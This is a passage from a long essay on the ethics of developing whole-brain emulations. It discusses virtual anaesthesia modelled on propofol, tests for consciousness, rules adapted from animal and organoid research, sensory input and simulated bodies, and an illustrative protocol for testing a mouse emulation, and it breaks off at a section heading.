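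Bradley and Saad think that Emma's development involves many distinct people. That is plausible for versions that have had years to diverge, but much less so for versions that share every memory except the last five seconds. Changing the parameters could still produce a distinct person if it altered the emulation's character or left it unable to recall its past.

A total of 50,000 seconds of pain is the same amount of suffering whether one victim has it all or 10,000 share it. But the number of victims affects whether developers can make amends. They could give the finished emulation a pleasant life to compensate for its own bad beginning, though Bradley and Saad doubt that this would undo the wrong. They point out that it couldn't compensate any other victim, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger.

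Developers could store rejected versions instead of deleting them. Bradley and Saad object that backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. This objection seems weak for a file that nobody runs. They also ask when developers should save a version, and what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups.

Bostrom and Shulman favour storing the most advanced current AIs so that people can revive them later and give them better lives. Ideally, developers would save the complete state at the end of every run, and Bostrom and Shulman think spending about 0.1% of the budget on this may be reasonable. If that costs too much, they recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct the final state exactly.

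This method would need very little storage for input-starved runs. Developers would keep one copy of the scan, plus the parameters and random numbers for each run, and would have almost no input to record. However, they could recover the final state only by running the emulation again without input, and if Duplication is true, the emulation would go through the whole experience a second time. They could avoid this by reviving the emulation from the original scan with working senses from the start, but it would lose five seconds of memory.

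## Whether an emulation can be run under anaesthesia

Missing input cannot harm an emulation that experiences nothing during a run. Anaesthetists routinely make people unconscious with drugs that act on parts of the neuron that a detailed model already includes. Developers might be able to create a virtual anaesthetic by changing a few numbers in the model to copy these effects. Simulations suggest that producing activity like that seen under anaesthesia is fairly easy, but knowing that experience has stopped is much harder. An unconscious emulation can also take only some of the tests that developers need.

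### What anaesthetics do to neurons

Neurons inhibit one another mainly by releasing GABA, a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Propofol and most anaesthetic gases make each inhibitory signal last longer by keeping the channels of one type of GABA receptor, GABA-A, open longer. Ketamine and xenon act mainly by blocking the NMDA receptor, which responds to the excitatory chemical glutamate. This shortens excitatory signals.

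Maria Sacha and her colleagues modelled both effects in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*. In their model, a spike increases the receiving neuron's conductance (how easily current flows through its channels), and the increase then fades:

G(t) = Q × e^(−t/τ)

Q is the size of the initial increase, and τ, the decay time, sets how fast it fades. The total effect of one spike over time is Q times τ. To imitate propofol, the team raised τ for inhibitory signals from 5 milliseconds to 7, which increases the total effect of each inhibitory spike by 40%. To imitate ketamine or xenon, they lowered τ for excitatory signals from 5 milliseconds to 3.75, which reduces the total effect of each excitatory spike by 25%.

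A third parameter, adaptation, makes a neuron harder to excite after it has fired. Each spike adds an opposing current, b, which fades with a time constant of half a second. At a steady firing rate, the opposing current averages b times the rate times 0.5 seconds. For a neuron firing 10 times a second, that is about 25 picoamperes if b is 5 picoamperes, and 600 if b is 120. Against 600 picoamperes, the neuron could not keep firing for long. In a living brain, the neuromodulator acetylcholine keeps adaptation weak during waking. In deep sleep, acetylcholine falls and adaptation grows stronger.

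### From three parameters to slow waves

Sacha and colleagues first tried these changes on a network of 10,000 neurons. They stimulated it for 120 milliseconds and checked whether it kept firing afterwards. With waking settings it did, because the network had two stable states, silence and sustained firing, and the stimulus moved it from the first to the second. When the team lengthened the inhibitory signals enough, sustained firing was no longer stable and the network fell silent.

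Strong adaptation also stops sustained firing, but only temporarily. The opposing current builds up as the neurons fire, until they can no longer sustain it. The current wears off during the silence that follows, random input can then restart the firing, and this cycle produces slow waves. Longer inhibition or shorter excitation reduces the adaptation needed to start the cycle, so an anaesthetised network can produce slow waves at a level of adaptation that would leave a waking network firing steadily.

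To simulate a whole human cortex, the team replaced individual neurons with equations for the average activity of large populations. They divided the cortex into 68 regions and connected these according to scans of human nerve fibres. Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, had already used the same design to simulate sleep. The two teams changed these settings in their whole-brain runs:

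| Simulated state | Adaptation (picoamperes) | Inhibitory decay (milliseconds) | Excitatory decay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking, Goldman | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Deep sleep, Goldman | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Waking, Sacha | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deep sleep, Sacha | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| Propofol, Sacha | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Ketamine or xenon, Sacha | 30 | 5 | 3.75 |

With no adaptation, the regions in Goldman and colleagues' model fired out of step, and their activity was strongest at about 10 cycles a second, as in a person resting awake. With adaptation at 60 picoamperes, slow waves appeared and the regions became more synchronised. The team then gave one region a 50-millisecond pulse. The response spread widely and lasted longer in the waking model, but stayed more local in the sleeping model. The perturbational complexity index fell sharply as adaptation rose from 40 to 60 picoamperes. Goldman and colleagues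 compared these results with published findings about sleeping and waking people, not with recordings from the person whose wiring they used.

Sacha's team made a more direct comparison, using brain scans of 26 people awake and under propofol. They measured how closely correlations in activity between brain regions matched the nerve fibre connections between them. The match was closer under propofol than during waking, and the model reproduced this change but exaggerated it. The match was also closer in deep sleep but not under ketamine, and the model reproduced both results.

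The model was less accurate on complexity scores for ketamine. Across 60 runs per condition, it produced low scores for both kinds of anaesthetic, which fits propofol and xenon but not ketamine. People given ketamine keep scores near waking levels while they dream. The model represents ketamine and xenon with the same change in τ, so a developer who copied that change would not know which drug it imitated. Propofol is therefore a better drug to imitate.

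### From a simulated cortex to an emulation

An emulation might need a separate setting for each brain region, because GABA-A receptors are denser in some regions than in others. *From neurotransmitters to networks* reviews work by Luppi and colleagues, who fitted a model to scans of awake people, then strengthened inhibition in each region in proportion to its receptor density. This brought the model closer to scans of the same people under propofol, and it worked better than strengthening inhibition equally everywhere or scrambling the receptor map.

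These models describe averages, so they leave out most of what makes an emulation a copy of a particular brain. Goldman and colleagues warn that theirs is inaccurate for fast rhythms and for adaptation above 100 picoamperes, a limit that Sacha's sleep setting exceeds. Cell-by-cell models can produce slow waves too. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* describes Hill and Tononi's model of the cortex and thalamus, which has more than 65,000 neurons and explains which ion channels generate the waves. According to *Modeling cortical synaptic effects of anesthesia and their cholinergic reversal*, changes at synapses account for anaesthesia fairly robustly across several types of model. So developers could probably give a faithful emulation the activity of an anaesthetised brain.

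If a poor emulation lacks adaptation, lengthening its inhibitory signals may silence it or simply slow its firing, and neither result would show how a brain responds to propofol. The virtual drug is least certain to act like the real one in early versions, which are also the ones developers know least about.

### Experience, pain, movement and memory

Anaesthetists often use different drugs to remove experience, relieve pain, stop movement and prevent memories. Major surgery requires all four effects, but only removing experience would reliably prevent distress in an emulation without sensory input.

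| What developers remove | Medical counterpart | Equivalent in an emulation | Effect on distress from missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | General anaesthetic | Settings that imitate propofol | Prevents it, if the settings work |
| Pain | Painkiller | Weaker pain signals, or no pain system | Leaves fear, confusion and boredom |
| Movement | Muscle relaxant | No connection from the motor neurons to a body | Hides it |
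| Memory | Amnesia-causing drug | A restart | Erases the record of it |

Sandberg told Live Science that researchers should avoid causing emulated animals pain, which might mean giving them "virtual painkillers or leaving out pain systems from the simulations". This makes sense for an experiment in which someone pinches a simulated mouse's tail. But an emulation run with little or no sensory input might be frightened because it can't feel its body, or restless because nothing happens, and neither feeling depends on signals from damaged tissue.

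A virtual painkiller might still relieve phantom limb pain, if the emulation had any. An accurate imitation of morphine might also make the emulation less afraid, because morphine affects emotion. But a calmer emulation would still be conscious, alone and without sensory input, and developers would have no good reason to rely on morphine's side effect when they could imitate an anaesthetic. Leaving out the pain system altogether would also make the emulation a worse copy of its original.

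Ordinary test runs are therefore already like surgery on a patient who has been given a muscle relaxant and a drug that causes amnesia, but perhaps not an anaesthetic.

### Patients who answer under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists can check whether a patient is aware under anaesthesia by using the isolated forearm technique. A muscle relaxant leaves patients unable to show that they are awake, so the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before giving it. The cuff keeps the relaxant out of the forearm, so a patient who is aware can squeeze that hand when asked. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, explains that the technique detects connected consciousness, meaning awareness of the surroundings, while it is happening. Asking patients afterwards misses many episodes because they seldom remember them.

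*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports tests on 260 anaesthetised adults just after intubation, when the anaesthetist puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6%) squeezed a hand on command, and five of the twelve squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Earlier data had suggested that as many as 37% might respond after a painful stimulus.

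In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded to commands. Women responded about twice as often as men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, nearly half of those who responded also indicated pain, and nobody remembered the commands. The team also read out nonsense statements. Thirteen people squeezed after a command but not after nonsense, but four did the opposite, so a squeeze doesn't always prove understanding.

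Monitors that estimate the depth of anaesthesia did not reliably identify the patients who responded. In the 2017 study, the monitors' scores before intubation averaged 54 for these patients and 42 for the others, but individual scores in the two groups overlapped. Developers who relied on a single measure of an emulation's activity could misjudge its state in the same way.

The rates of response under anaesthesia may not carry over to emulations. Patients in Lennertz's study were less likely to respond if they received anaesthetic continuously until intubation, plausibly because a single dose starts to wear off. An anaesthetic simulated through a model's settings would not wear off, and an input-starved run involves nothing as painful as a breathing tube. But the neurons in a faithful emulation would adjust their own sensitivity, and might partly undo the anaesthetic if strong inhibition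 kept them quiet for simulated hours or days.

### Checking an emulation for experience

Developers could build a version of the forearm test by sending speech to a human emulation's auditory system and reading the motor neurons that control its hand. The test requires an emulation that can hear and understand instructions, which rules out emulated mice and most early versions. It would also miss disconnected consciousness, since a dreaming patient does not respond to the anaesthetist. Any consciousness in an emulation without input would be disconnected, so the test would be useless in the runs that raise concern about sensory deprivation.

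If the emulation is of a human, developers could instead wake it and ask whether it had been dreaming. They could do this much more thoroughly than researchers can with sleepers, by saving the emulation at hundreds of moments during an anaesthetised run, restoring normal settings from each saved point and asking at once, before it could forget. Even so, an emulation that reported no dream might still have had one. This method also needs an emulation that can hear and speak.

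With earlier versions, developers can only measure the activity itself, using signs such as slow waves and the perturbational complexity index. Both can mislead, but developers have an advantage over anaesthetists. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing or dangerously lower their blood pressure, so anaesthetists have reason to give no more than they need. An emulation without a body faces neither danger, so developers could strengthen inhibition well beyond the point where slow waves appear, until the cortex was silent most of the time. That would make experience much less likely, but it would leave less activity to test.

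### Access, monitoring and prevention

Bradley and Saad, the philosophers who imagined Emma's treatment, have also proposed Access Monitor Prevent, a way to prevent digital suffering. Developers would create an advanced digital system only if they could find out what it experiences. They would then monitor it and keep it out of any state associated with suffering in humans.

The access comes from David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" thought experiment. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

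1. A person looks at a red apple while scientists replace their neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do the same job.
2. Suppose that the finished chip brain would see the apple as green.
3. Somewhere in the series there must then be two neighbouring stages, differing in no more than a tenth of the brain, between which the colour changes.
4. By switching back and forth between these stages, the scientists could make the apple flip between red and green.
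5. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the person would go on saying that the apple looked red and that nothing had changed.

Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational person would fail to notice such a large change. They conclude that the chip brain's experiences, if it has any, must be similar to the original's. Their argument requires only that the laws of nature would allow the replacement, not that anyone carry it out. Seth, who doubts that anyone could make such chips, would presumably deny that the laws of nature allow it.

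This strategy suits emulations because developers build them to have the same functional organisation as a brain. A machine-learning system has a very different organisation, so no comparable series of small steps connects it to a person. Bradley and Saad therefore see a moral reason to prioritise emulation over other ways of creating digital minds.

Bradley and Saad's Access Monitor Prevent strategy works much less well for test runs. Developers would have to establish that a system matches a normally functioning human before they ran it, but they carry out test runs because they don't yet know whether it does. They could not find out by trial and error, because the trials would themselves create systems that the strategy forbids. Taken literally, the strategy would permit a finished emulation but prohibit the usual way of developing one. It also covers only copies of humans, and Bradley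 and Saad leave its extension to animals for later work.

The dancing qualia argument doesn't help much with anaesthesia either. It depends on someone who would notice the colour changing, and an anaesthetised person would not, so it can't directly show that imitation propofol removes an emulation's experience as real propofol removes a patient's. Bradley and Saad consider extending their test to people who have taken drugs, but only if others can tell what those people are experiencing, which the forearm studies show is difficult during surgery.

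Bradley and Saad also make a suggestion closer to virtual anaesthesia, that developers remove several features that leading theories consider necessary for consciousness, such as a global workspace. This would make consciousness less likely even if developers did not know which theory was correct. Bradley and Saad advise doing this for the system's entire existence, because permanently taking consciousness away from a system that had it might harm it much as death would. They also warn that removing a workspace might frustrate the system's goals and so increase the risk of suffering if it stayed conscious. Imitating propofol seems safer in this respect, since people have already taken the real drug.

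### Pig brains and fetuses

Vrselja's team took a similar precaution with the revived pig brains. The activity-suppressing drug in their solution protected the cells and also made consciousness less likely to return. The team monitored the brains' electrical activity, ready to give an anaesthetic and lower the temperature if organised activity appeared. They could take these precautions without first settling whether a revived pig brain could be conscious. They mostly wanted to study circulation and cell survival, which they could do in a brain that was almost certainly unconscious. Developers could take the same approach with any test that doesn't need a waking brain.

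Pregnancy may offer a natural precedent. In 2005, David Mellor and colleagues argued that a fetus is never awake because chemicals such as adenosine and certain steroids, together with the warmth and buoyancy of the womb, keep it in sleep-like states until birth. Some of these steroids act on GABA-A receptors, as the anaesthetic propofol does. If Mellor and colleagues are right, a brain can develop for months and form working circuits before it first wakes, and developers might likewise keep an emulation asleep while they build it.

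Critics note that much of the evidence comes from fetal sheep, and that human fetuses react to surgery, for which doctors commonly give them pain relief or an anaesthetic. A fetus may also have experiences while in a sleep-like state. Late in pregnancy, it spends much of its time in a forerunner of REM sleep, the stage in which adults have their most vivid dreams. The fetus is also a poor precedent for missing sensory input, because it can hear its mother's voice and feel the wall of the womb.

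### What an unconscious emulation can still be tested for

Developers want a copy that thinks and acts as the original did, but an anaesthetised emulation does neither. It can't find its way through a maze, name the colour a word is printed in or recall its childhood. Developers also can't compare its spontaneous activity with recordings from an awake animal, because the two ought to differ.

Developers can compare an anaesthetised emulation's activity with recordings from anaesthetised or sleeping animals. *Scaling of a Large-Scale Simulation of Synchronous Slow-Wave and Asynchronous Awake-Like Activity* notes that researchers increasingly see slow waves as an ideal test bed for calibrating networks of spiking neurons, because the activity is simple. Developers could check how often the waves occur, how fast they travel and how long the silences between them last. They could also detect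 some numerical errors by halving the time step and seeing whether the waves change.

Slow waves can also reveal wiring mistakes. In the sleeping version of their model, Goldman and colleagues found that the timing of the waves was most regular between regions about 65 millimetres apart. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the connection strengths. A test might therefore detect badly scrambled connections even while the emulation is unconscious.

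Some sensory tests are possible too. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats respond best to lines at a particular angle. Developers could show lines to an anaesthetised emulation and check that the right cells respond. They could also test single neurons and small circuits without running the rest of the brain.

These tests could greatly reduce the number of waking runs. Sacha's model changes only three settings between waking, sleep and anaesthesia. In the earlier example of ten settings with three candidate values each, fixing seven of them under anaesthesia would leave only 27 of the 59,049 combinations to test in waking runs.

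That estimate is optimistic, because the simplicity that makes slow waves easy to study also makes them easy to reproduce through the wrong mechanism. Sacha's team produced them in three different ways, and the complexity scores did not distinguish the two kinds of anaesthetic. Many faulty emulations might likewise look correct while unconscious. Researchers also don't fully understand how the cortex changes from slow waves to waking activity, so an emulation that behaves correctly while unconscious may still have faults that developers would discover only by waking it.

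## Rules that would make development runs acceptable

Nobody appears to have published numerical limits for emulation test runs, such as a maximum time without input or a maximum number of restarts. Bradley and Saad write that researchers who run large brain simulations often seem not to consider the ethics at all. They cite a 2024 paper by Jung and colleagues, who simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on living people, have no limitations.

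Groups that promote emulation have begun to work on such rules. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing an ethics framework that covers researchers' responsibilities, patients' consent and the effects on society, according to its *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). The foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists responsibility for an emulated mind's wellbeing among the questions people must answer before the technology matures. Linssen and Koene want regulations on minimum fidelity. They also want clear liability when an emulation starts with a defect, or when running it for a long time at too low a fidelity damages it. Such liability would help an emulation that testing had damaged, but it might not cover a short run without senses, which could be terrifying and leave no damage.

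Until someone writes rules for emulations, developers can borrow from those for laboratory animals and from proposals for lab-grown brain tissue.

### Rules for laboratory animals

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 classifies animal procedures by how much pain, suffering or distress the animal is likely to experience. The classes are mild, moderate, severe and non-recovery. In non-recovery procedures, the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up.

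A run under virtual anaesthesia would fit the non-recovery class if developers never woke the emulation. If they did wake it, they would have to classify the run by what the emulation might feel afterwards, as a laboratory does when a mouse recovers from surgery. A waking run without senses is harder to classify. The directive lists prolonged isolation of social animals, such as dogs and monkeys, as a severe procedure, and losing every sense would isolate a mouse far more completely. But the class also depends on how long the distress lasts, and a test run may last only five seconds.

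The directive also restricts the reuse of animals that have already been through a severe procedure. This would do little to limit restarts, because each restart returns the emulation to its state before any procedure. A laboratory could also count 10,000 runs from one scan as a single animal. Limits for emulations would therefore have to apply to total simulated time.

Before an experiment, laboratories also set humane endpoints, which are signs that researchers use to decide when to stop and either treat or kill the animal. For mice, a common one is the loss of about a fifth of their body weight. Developers can stop more easily, since they can pause an emulation immediately without deleting it, but they will find it harder to choose the sign, because an emulation without a body can't lose weight or stop grooming.

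Bostrom (2018) explains in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that every UK research project on living vertebrates or cephalopods (such as octopuses) needs a licence, and that applicants must weigh the project's benefits against its harms. The laboratory and all project staff also need licences. Medical researchers must follow the "Three Rs": replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and refine methods to reduce suffering. Bostrom suggests that something similar could guide research on some digital minds.

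The Three Rs of animal research apply quite well to test runs. For replacement, the Carboncopies Foundation is already generating synthetic brains whose wiring and behaviour are known exactly, so that researchers can check their reconstruction methods against them. The project is meant to improve validation, but it also lets teams find faults that they would otherwise have to find in an emulated mouse. For reduction, testers can study the recording of a run instead of repeating it. Refinement could mean anaesthetic settings or a more stimulating virtual environment.

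Sandberg's principle that developers should treat an emulation like the corresponding animal gives different results in different countries. The main American law on animal research, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, so a developer who promised to follow only that act would have no obligations to an emulated mouse. Other American rules do protect rats and mice in federally funded research.

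### Rules for brain organoids

Organoids raise a similar problem, because researchers change organoids' capabilities from one experiment to the next. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Henry Greely isn't worried about present organoids, but he points out that 20 of them connected could be about the size of a mouse brain. He says researchers may cause pain to mice only under regulation, whereas with organoids "there's nobody to regulate them".

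Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California in November 2025 to discuss oversight of human neural organoids and assembloids, which are several organoids joined together. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* summarises their proposals. Participants suggested comparing organoids with animals of known abilities and watching for signs such as sustained rhythmic activity or responses to stimuli. They also wanted review triggers, meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethics review before work continued, but they did not set numerical values for them. In its *Neural organoids Report Recommendations*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly asks for guidance on which features of a model, and which experimental steps, might indicate sentience.

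Repeating the review whenever an emulation changes in specified ways suits emulations better than a single approval at the start. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference observed that animal welfare committees judge a procedure by what a given species can feel, and that this works less well if human brain tissue might change an animal's abilities. An emulation's abilities may change with every new version. Good triggers for a new review would be adding a working arousal system, neuromodulators or neurons that adjust their own sensitivity, or moving the model to brain-like hardware. Each of these changes could give a mind to a model that was previously harmless to run, or make missing input worse for it. Size would be a poor trigger, since Izhikevich's simulation of 100 billion neurons gave little cause for concern.

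Most of the working groups at Asilomar preferred guidance to binding regulation and warned that a slow, bureaucratic system would fail. Some suggested that journals could require proof of an ethics review and that funders could make grants conditional on following the guidance. These measures would be easier to enforce on universities than on a private company that doesn't need grants or publications.

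### Who should set the limits

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues for taking precautions in proportion to the risk without waiting for proof that a system can feel. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to identify what might harm it and design precautions. A faithful mouse emulation would very likely qualify, while today's fly models are much weaker candidates.

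Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge whether a precaution is proportionate. They would ask whether it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent with how society handles similar risks. A rule that developers must record the input in every run would pass most of these tests, but it would not be adequate alone, because a log doesn't give the emulation any sensation. Metzinger's moratorium would be adequate, but more burdensome than necessary if developers could learn most of what they need from unconscious runs.

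In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski is less confident that any central authority would protect emulations. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but who would also give a man called Balthasar a device that can change the child's personality and moods or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. The real world is somewhere in between, and the regulators who watch Balthasar are no more reliable than he is.

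As evidence, Chomanski cites several studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He adds that researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether the ethics boards that review experiments protect anyone. He therefore suggests making agencies or countries compete to protect emulated people. Those who could earn money might pay an agency to protect them and switch if the service was poor, or choose their citizenship from countries competing for their taxes. If an emulation would be the same person as the original, that person could hire an agency before being scanned.

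This last idea could work for test runs of a human emulation. Volunteers could agree in advance how many simulated seconds developers may run the emulation without sensory input, and an agency could check the logs. But an emulation can't switch agencies during a run, and an emulated mouse can't hire one at all. For animals, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue developers who abuse emulations and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give people a reason to want abuse, since they would be rewarded for finding it, and suggests that liability insurers might limit the problem.

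Outsiders could not sue over a run they never heard about, so this proposal needs compulsory records. An insurer might insist on the same records before covering a laboratory. A licensing body could therefore require the records and let others check them for violations, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on the regulator.

### Noise, recordings and a simulated body

Any rule that sets a minimum level of sensory input has to specify what kind. Noise is the easiest to supply, and it might prevent bursts and phantom images. But it should not count as sensory input, because it gives the emulation nothing to recognise, may be harder to bear than silence and might even help to wake an isolated cortex.

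Replayed recordings have the structure that noise lacks. Developers could film a cage from a mouse's height, record the sounds inside and use models of the eye and ear to turn both into nerve signals. This would also be scientifically useful, because they could directly compare the emulation's responses with those of a living mouse that received the same signals.

Recorded sensory input becomes a problem when the emulation tries to act. It may try to turn its head to the left while the recorded view moves to the right, or try to run while receiving leg signals recorded from an animal lying still. A person in that position might feel paralysed, or feel that someone else was moving their body. Recordings are therefore safer for things an animal can't control, such as distant sounds or the warmth of the air. A recording from an animal at rest would also cause fewer conflicts than one from an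 animal exploring a maze, although conflicts would still arise if the emulation tried to get up.

A simulated body in a closed loop avoids this conflict. It can be simple, but it should suit the species. Sight and sound might be enough for a human in a short test. A mouse depends much more on its whiskers and sense of smell, so a dim nest with a few textures and familiar odours might be better than a detailed landscape. The body should also send the signals of a healthy heart, lungs and gut, because their absence might feel like suffocation.

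The body and its surroundings have to run on simulated time. If an emulation ran at the slowest speed of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, a live camera would show it a world moving 32 times too fast. A robot would have the same problem. A simulated body can pause until the brain finishes each step.

### The carried kittens

An experiment on kittens helps to show whether input that an animal doesn't control is enough. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported raising pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day inside a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, linked by a mechanical arm to a small gondola that carried the other, so both moved the same way and saw much the same things. The carried kitten could move its head and legs, but its steps did not move the gondola.

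The walking kittens learned to use their sight normally. They put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided what looked like a steep drop. The carried kittens did none of this until they had spent a couple of days moving freely in the light.

The carried kittens evidently could not learn how sight relates to movement just by seeing. If developers build an emulation from average data and expect it to learn as a young animal does, it will probably need a closed loop, in which its movements change what it senses, for the same reason. An emulation of an adult mouse would already know how sight relates to movement, and it would have no chance to unlearn this in a short run or with fixed synapses. In a long run with working synapses, recordings that did not change with its movements might gradually degrade that knowledge.

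Held and Hein measured the kittens' skill but not their distress, so the carried kittens may have been content. Their experiment is therefore a good reason to expect that an emulation raised on recordings would develop badly, but only a weak reason to think that a few minutes of recordings would hurt an adult. For short runs, a recording that conflicts as little as possible with the emulation's movements may be an acceptable second best, while longer waking runs should have a closed loop.

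### A body may make a mind more likely

Connecting an emulation to a body may have a serious drawback, because it removes a reason for thinking the emulation is not conscious. The 2025 Asilomar Conference argues that present organoids are not conscious partly because, unless researchers transplant them into an animal, they have no sense organs, no way to act and no internal environment to regulate.

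McKeown (2023) describes the same difficulty in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. Simple, isolated organoids are less likely to be conscious, and so less likely to suffer, but they reveal less about human illness. Joining them to sensory tissue makes them more useful but may also make them conscious. Researchers who don't know what consciousness requires can only guess whether they are hurting anyone, which is why the title refers to the party game.

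Developers could compare the expected harm of running an emulation with and without a body. As an invented example, suppose that a run without a body has a 2% chance of containing a mind, and that the harm to such a mind would be 10 on an arbitrary scale. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If a simple body raises the chance of a mind to 10% but reduces the harm to 1, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, half as much.

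Fairly small changes to these numbers reverse the result:

| Invented assumption | Without a body | With a body | Lower expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.2 | 0.1 | With a body |
| The body raises the chance of a mind to 30% | 0.2 | 0.3 | Without |
| Harm without a body is only 4 | 0.08 | 0.1 | Without |
| Harm with a body is still 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Without |
| The chance of a mind without a body is only 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.1 | Without |
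| Developers run the version with a body for three times as long | 0.2 | 0.3 | Without |
| The chance of a mind is already 20% without a body | 2 | At most 1 | With a body |

The last row matters most as models improve. If a model without a body already has a 20% chance of having a mind, adding a body can make a mind at most five times as likely, because the chance can't exceed 100%. If the body also cuts the harm to a tenth, the expected harm must fall. The same cut in harm lowers the expected harm whenever the chance without a body is above 10%. The dilemma is therefore most serious for crude models that probably have no mind, and less serious for faithful ones.

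Estimates of the risk also depend on which theory of consciousness one accepts. On Thompson and Cosmelli's view, adding a body could make an emulation conscious and so create the whole risk of suffering. On theories that place consciousness entirely within the brain, a faithful emulation with a working arousal system may be about as likely to be conscious with or without a body, and a body would only make it more comfortable.

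Anaesthetic settings could let developers avoid the choice in some tests. If these settings reduced the chance of a mind to 0.1%, the expected harm without a body would be 0.01, with the harm still set at 10. The 0.1% is invented too, but the example shows why developers should keep the emulation unconscious in every test that allows it, and then give it a body before they wake it.

McKeown considers another approach for organoids, in which researchers would deliberately create conscious ones to find out where consciousness begins, then keep all later ones below that point. McKeown rejects this plan because research on some brain disorders will need models complex enough to suffer, and may need to put them under stress. The plan would work no better for emulations. If mice are conscious and computation is enough for consciousness, a successful mouse emulation is conscious too, so developers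 can't finish the project while staying below the threshold.

### A specimen protocol for a mouse

The protocol below is an illustration for a team building a faithful mouse emulation. All its limits are invented, and a real committee might choose very different ones.

| Stage | What the team runs | Input | Longest run (simulated) | Total (simulated) | The run stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
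| Parts | Neurons, circuits and single regions, but never the cortex with a working arousal system | Whatever the test needs | 10 minutes | No cap, but the team logs every run | A pulse produces a widespread and varied response |
| Sleep-like runs | The whole brain, with settings that imitate propofol | Signals from a healthy, resting body | 60 seconds | 50 hours | Slow waves disappear, or complexity rises above the range for anaesthetised mice |
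| Waking runs | The whole brain, with a simple body in a virtual nest | Closed loop | 30 seconds at first, later 5 minutes | 10 hours | Signs of distress appear, a sensory channel fails or a burst fills the network |

These caps would still allow useful work. In the earlier example, the team has to choose between three values for each of ten settings. If it can choose the values of seven settings in sleep-like runs, there are 2,187 combinations to try, and one 60-second run of each takes about 36 simulated hours. The other three settings leave 27 combinations. The team could test each combination in 40 waking runs of 30 seconds, using nine of its ten hours. Trying all 59,049 combinations in waking runs would take 492 hours, even with a single 30-second run of each.

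The time limits for waking runs are short because strange perceptions can begin within 15 minutes in people who have lost only light and sound, and nobody knows how much sooner an emulation with a crude body might be affected. Each waking run would begin with the emulation asleep in its nest. The software would wake it gradually and put it back to sleep before saving its state, so that no later run would start with the emulation afraid.

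For every run, the team would log the model's settings, its starting state, the hardware, the simulated time and what each sensory channel carried, including whether the signals had any structure. If the team ran ten copies at once, it would count the time ten times, on the more cautious assumption that identical runs contain separate experiences.

Software would have to apply the stopping rule. At a hundred times natural speed, an emulation would live through more than three minutes in the two seconds a technician might take to press a button. The program would monitor the emulation for signs that researchers had first measured in living mice, such as freezing, repeated escape attempts and activity in the neurons that trigger stress hormones. The body is also useful because it gives the emulation a way to show distress.

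Pausing would end the experience, but the saved state would still be that of a frightened animal. The team should not restart from it to investigate the fault, since the recording already shows what happened. It could store that state, or resume it only under anaesthetic settings or in conditions designed to calm the animal. If the team had to stop 3 of any 20 waking runs because of distress, it would go back to sleep-like runs. Someone outside the team would approve each new stage and any increase in the caps.

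### Who would accept the protocol

Sandberg could probably accept most of this protocol, since it treats the emulation much as a careful laboratory would treat a mouse. He would also ask what happens to flawed versions the team stops using. The protocol does not require the team to keep them running for life, though the team could store them at little cost.

Metzinger would presumably reject the waking runs because the team would knowingly risk creating artificial consciousness. He might also reject the sleep-like runs, because the team does them to build something that can wake up. Bradley and Saad's Access Monitor Prevent strategy rules out trial and error, so it would not permit the protocol either.

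Seth would expect no emulation on a digital computer to be conscious at any stage, but he might still welcome the precautions in case he is wrong. A supporter of integrated information theory would care more about the hardware than the stages. They could approve every run on an ordinary computer and still demand a new review before the same model moved to a neuromorphic one.

Thompson and Cosmelli's view implies that the first two stages are harmless and that the risk begins when the team connects a body, though they might doubt that a simulated body is enough to create that risk. McKeown argues that the possible medical treatments justify risking suffering in organoids. Someone who applied this argument to emulations might object to a ten-hour limit if a longer test could help patients.

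A hedonist would want to know how an emulation feels during the waking runs but would not mind if the team deleted a contented one afterwards. Someone who believes that a mouse can have an interest in staying alive might object to the deletion more than to the runs.

### Cost and false reassurance

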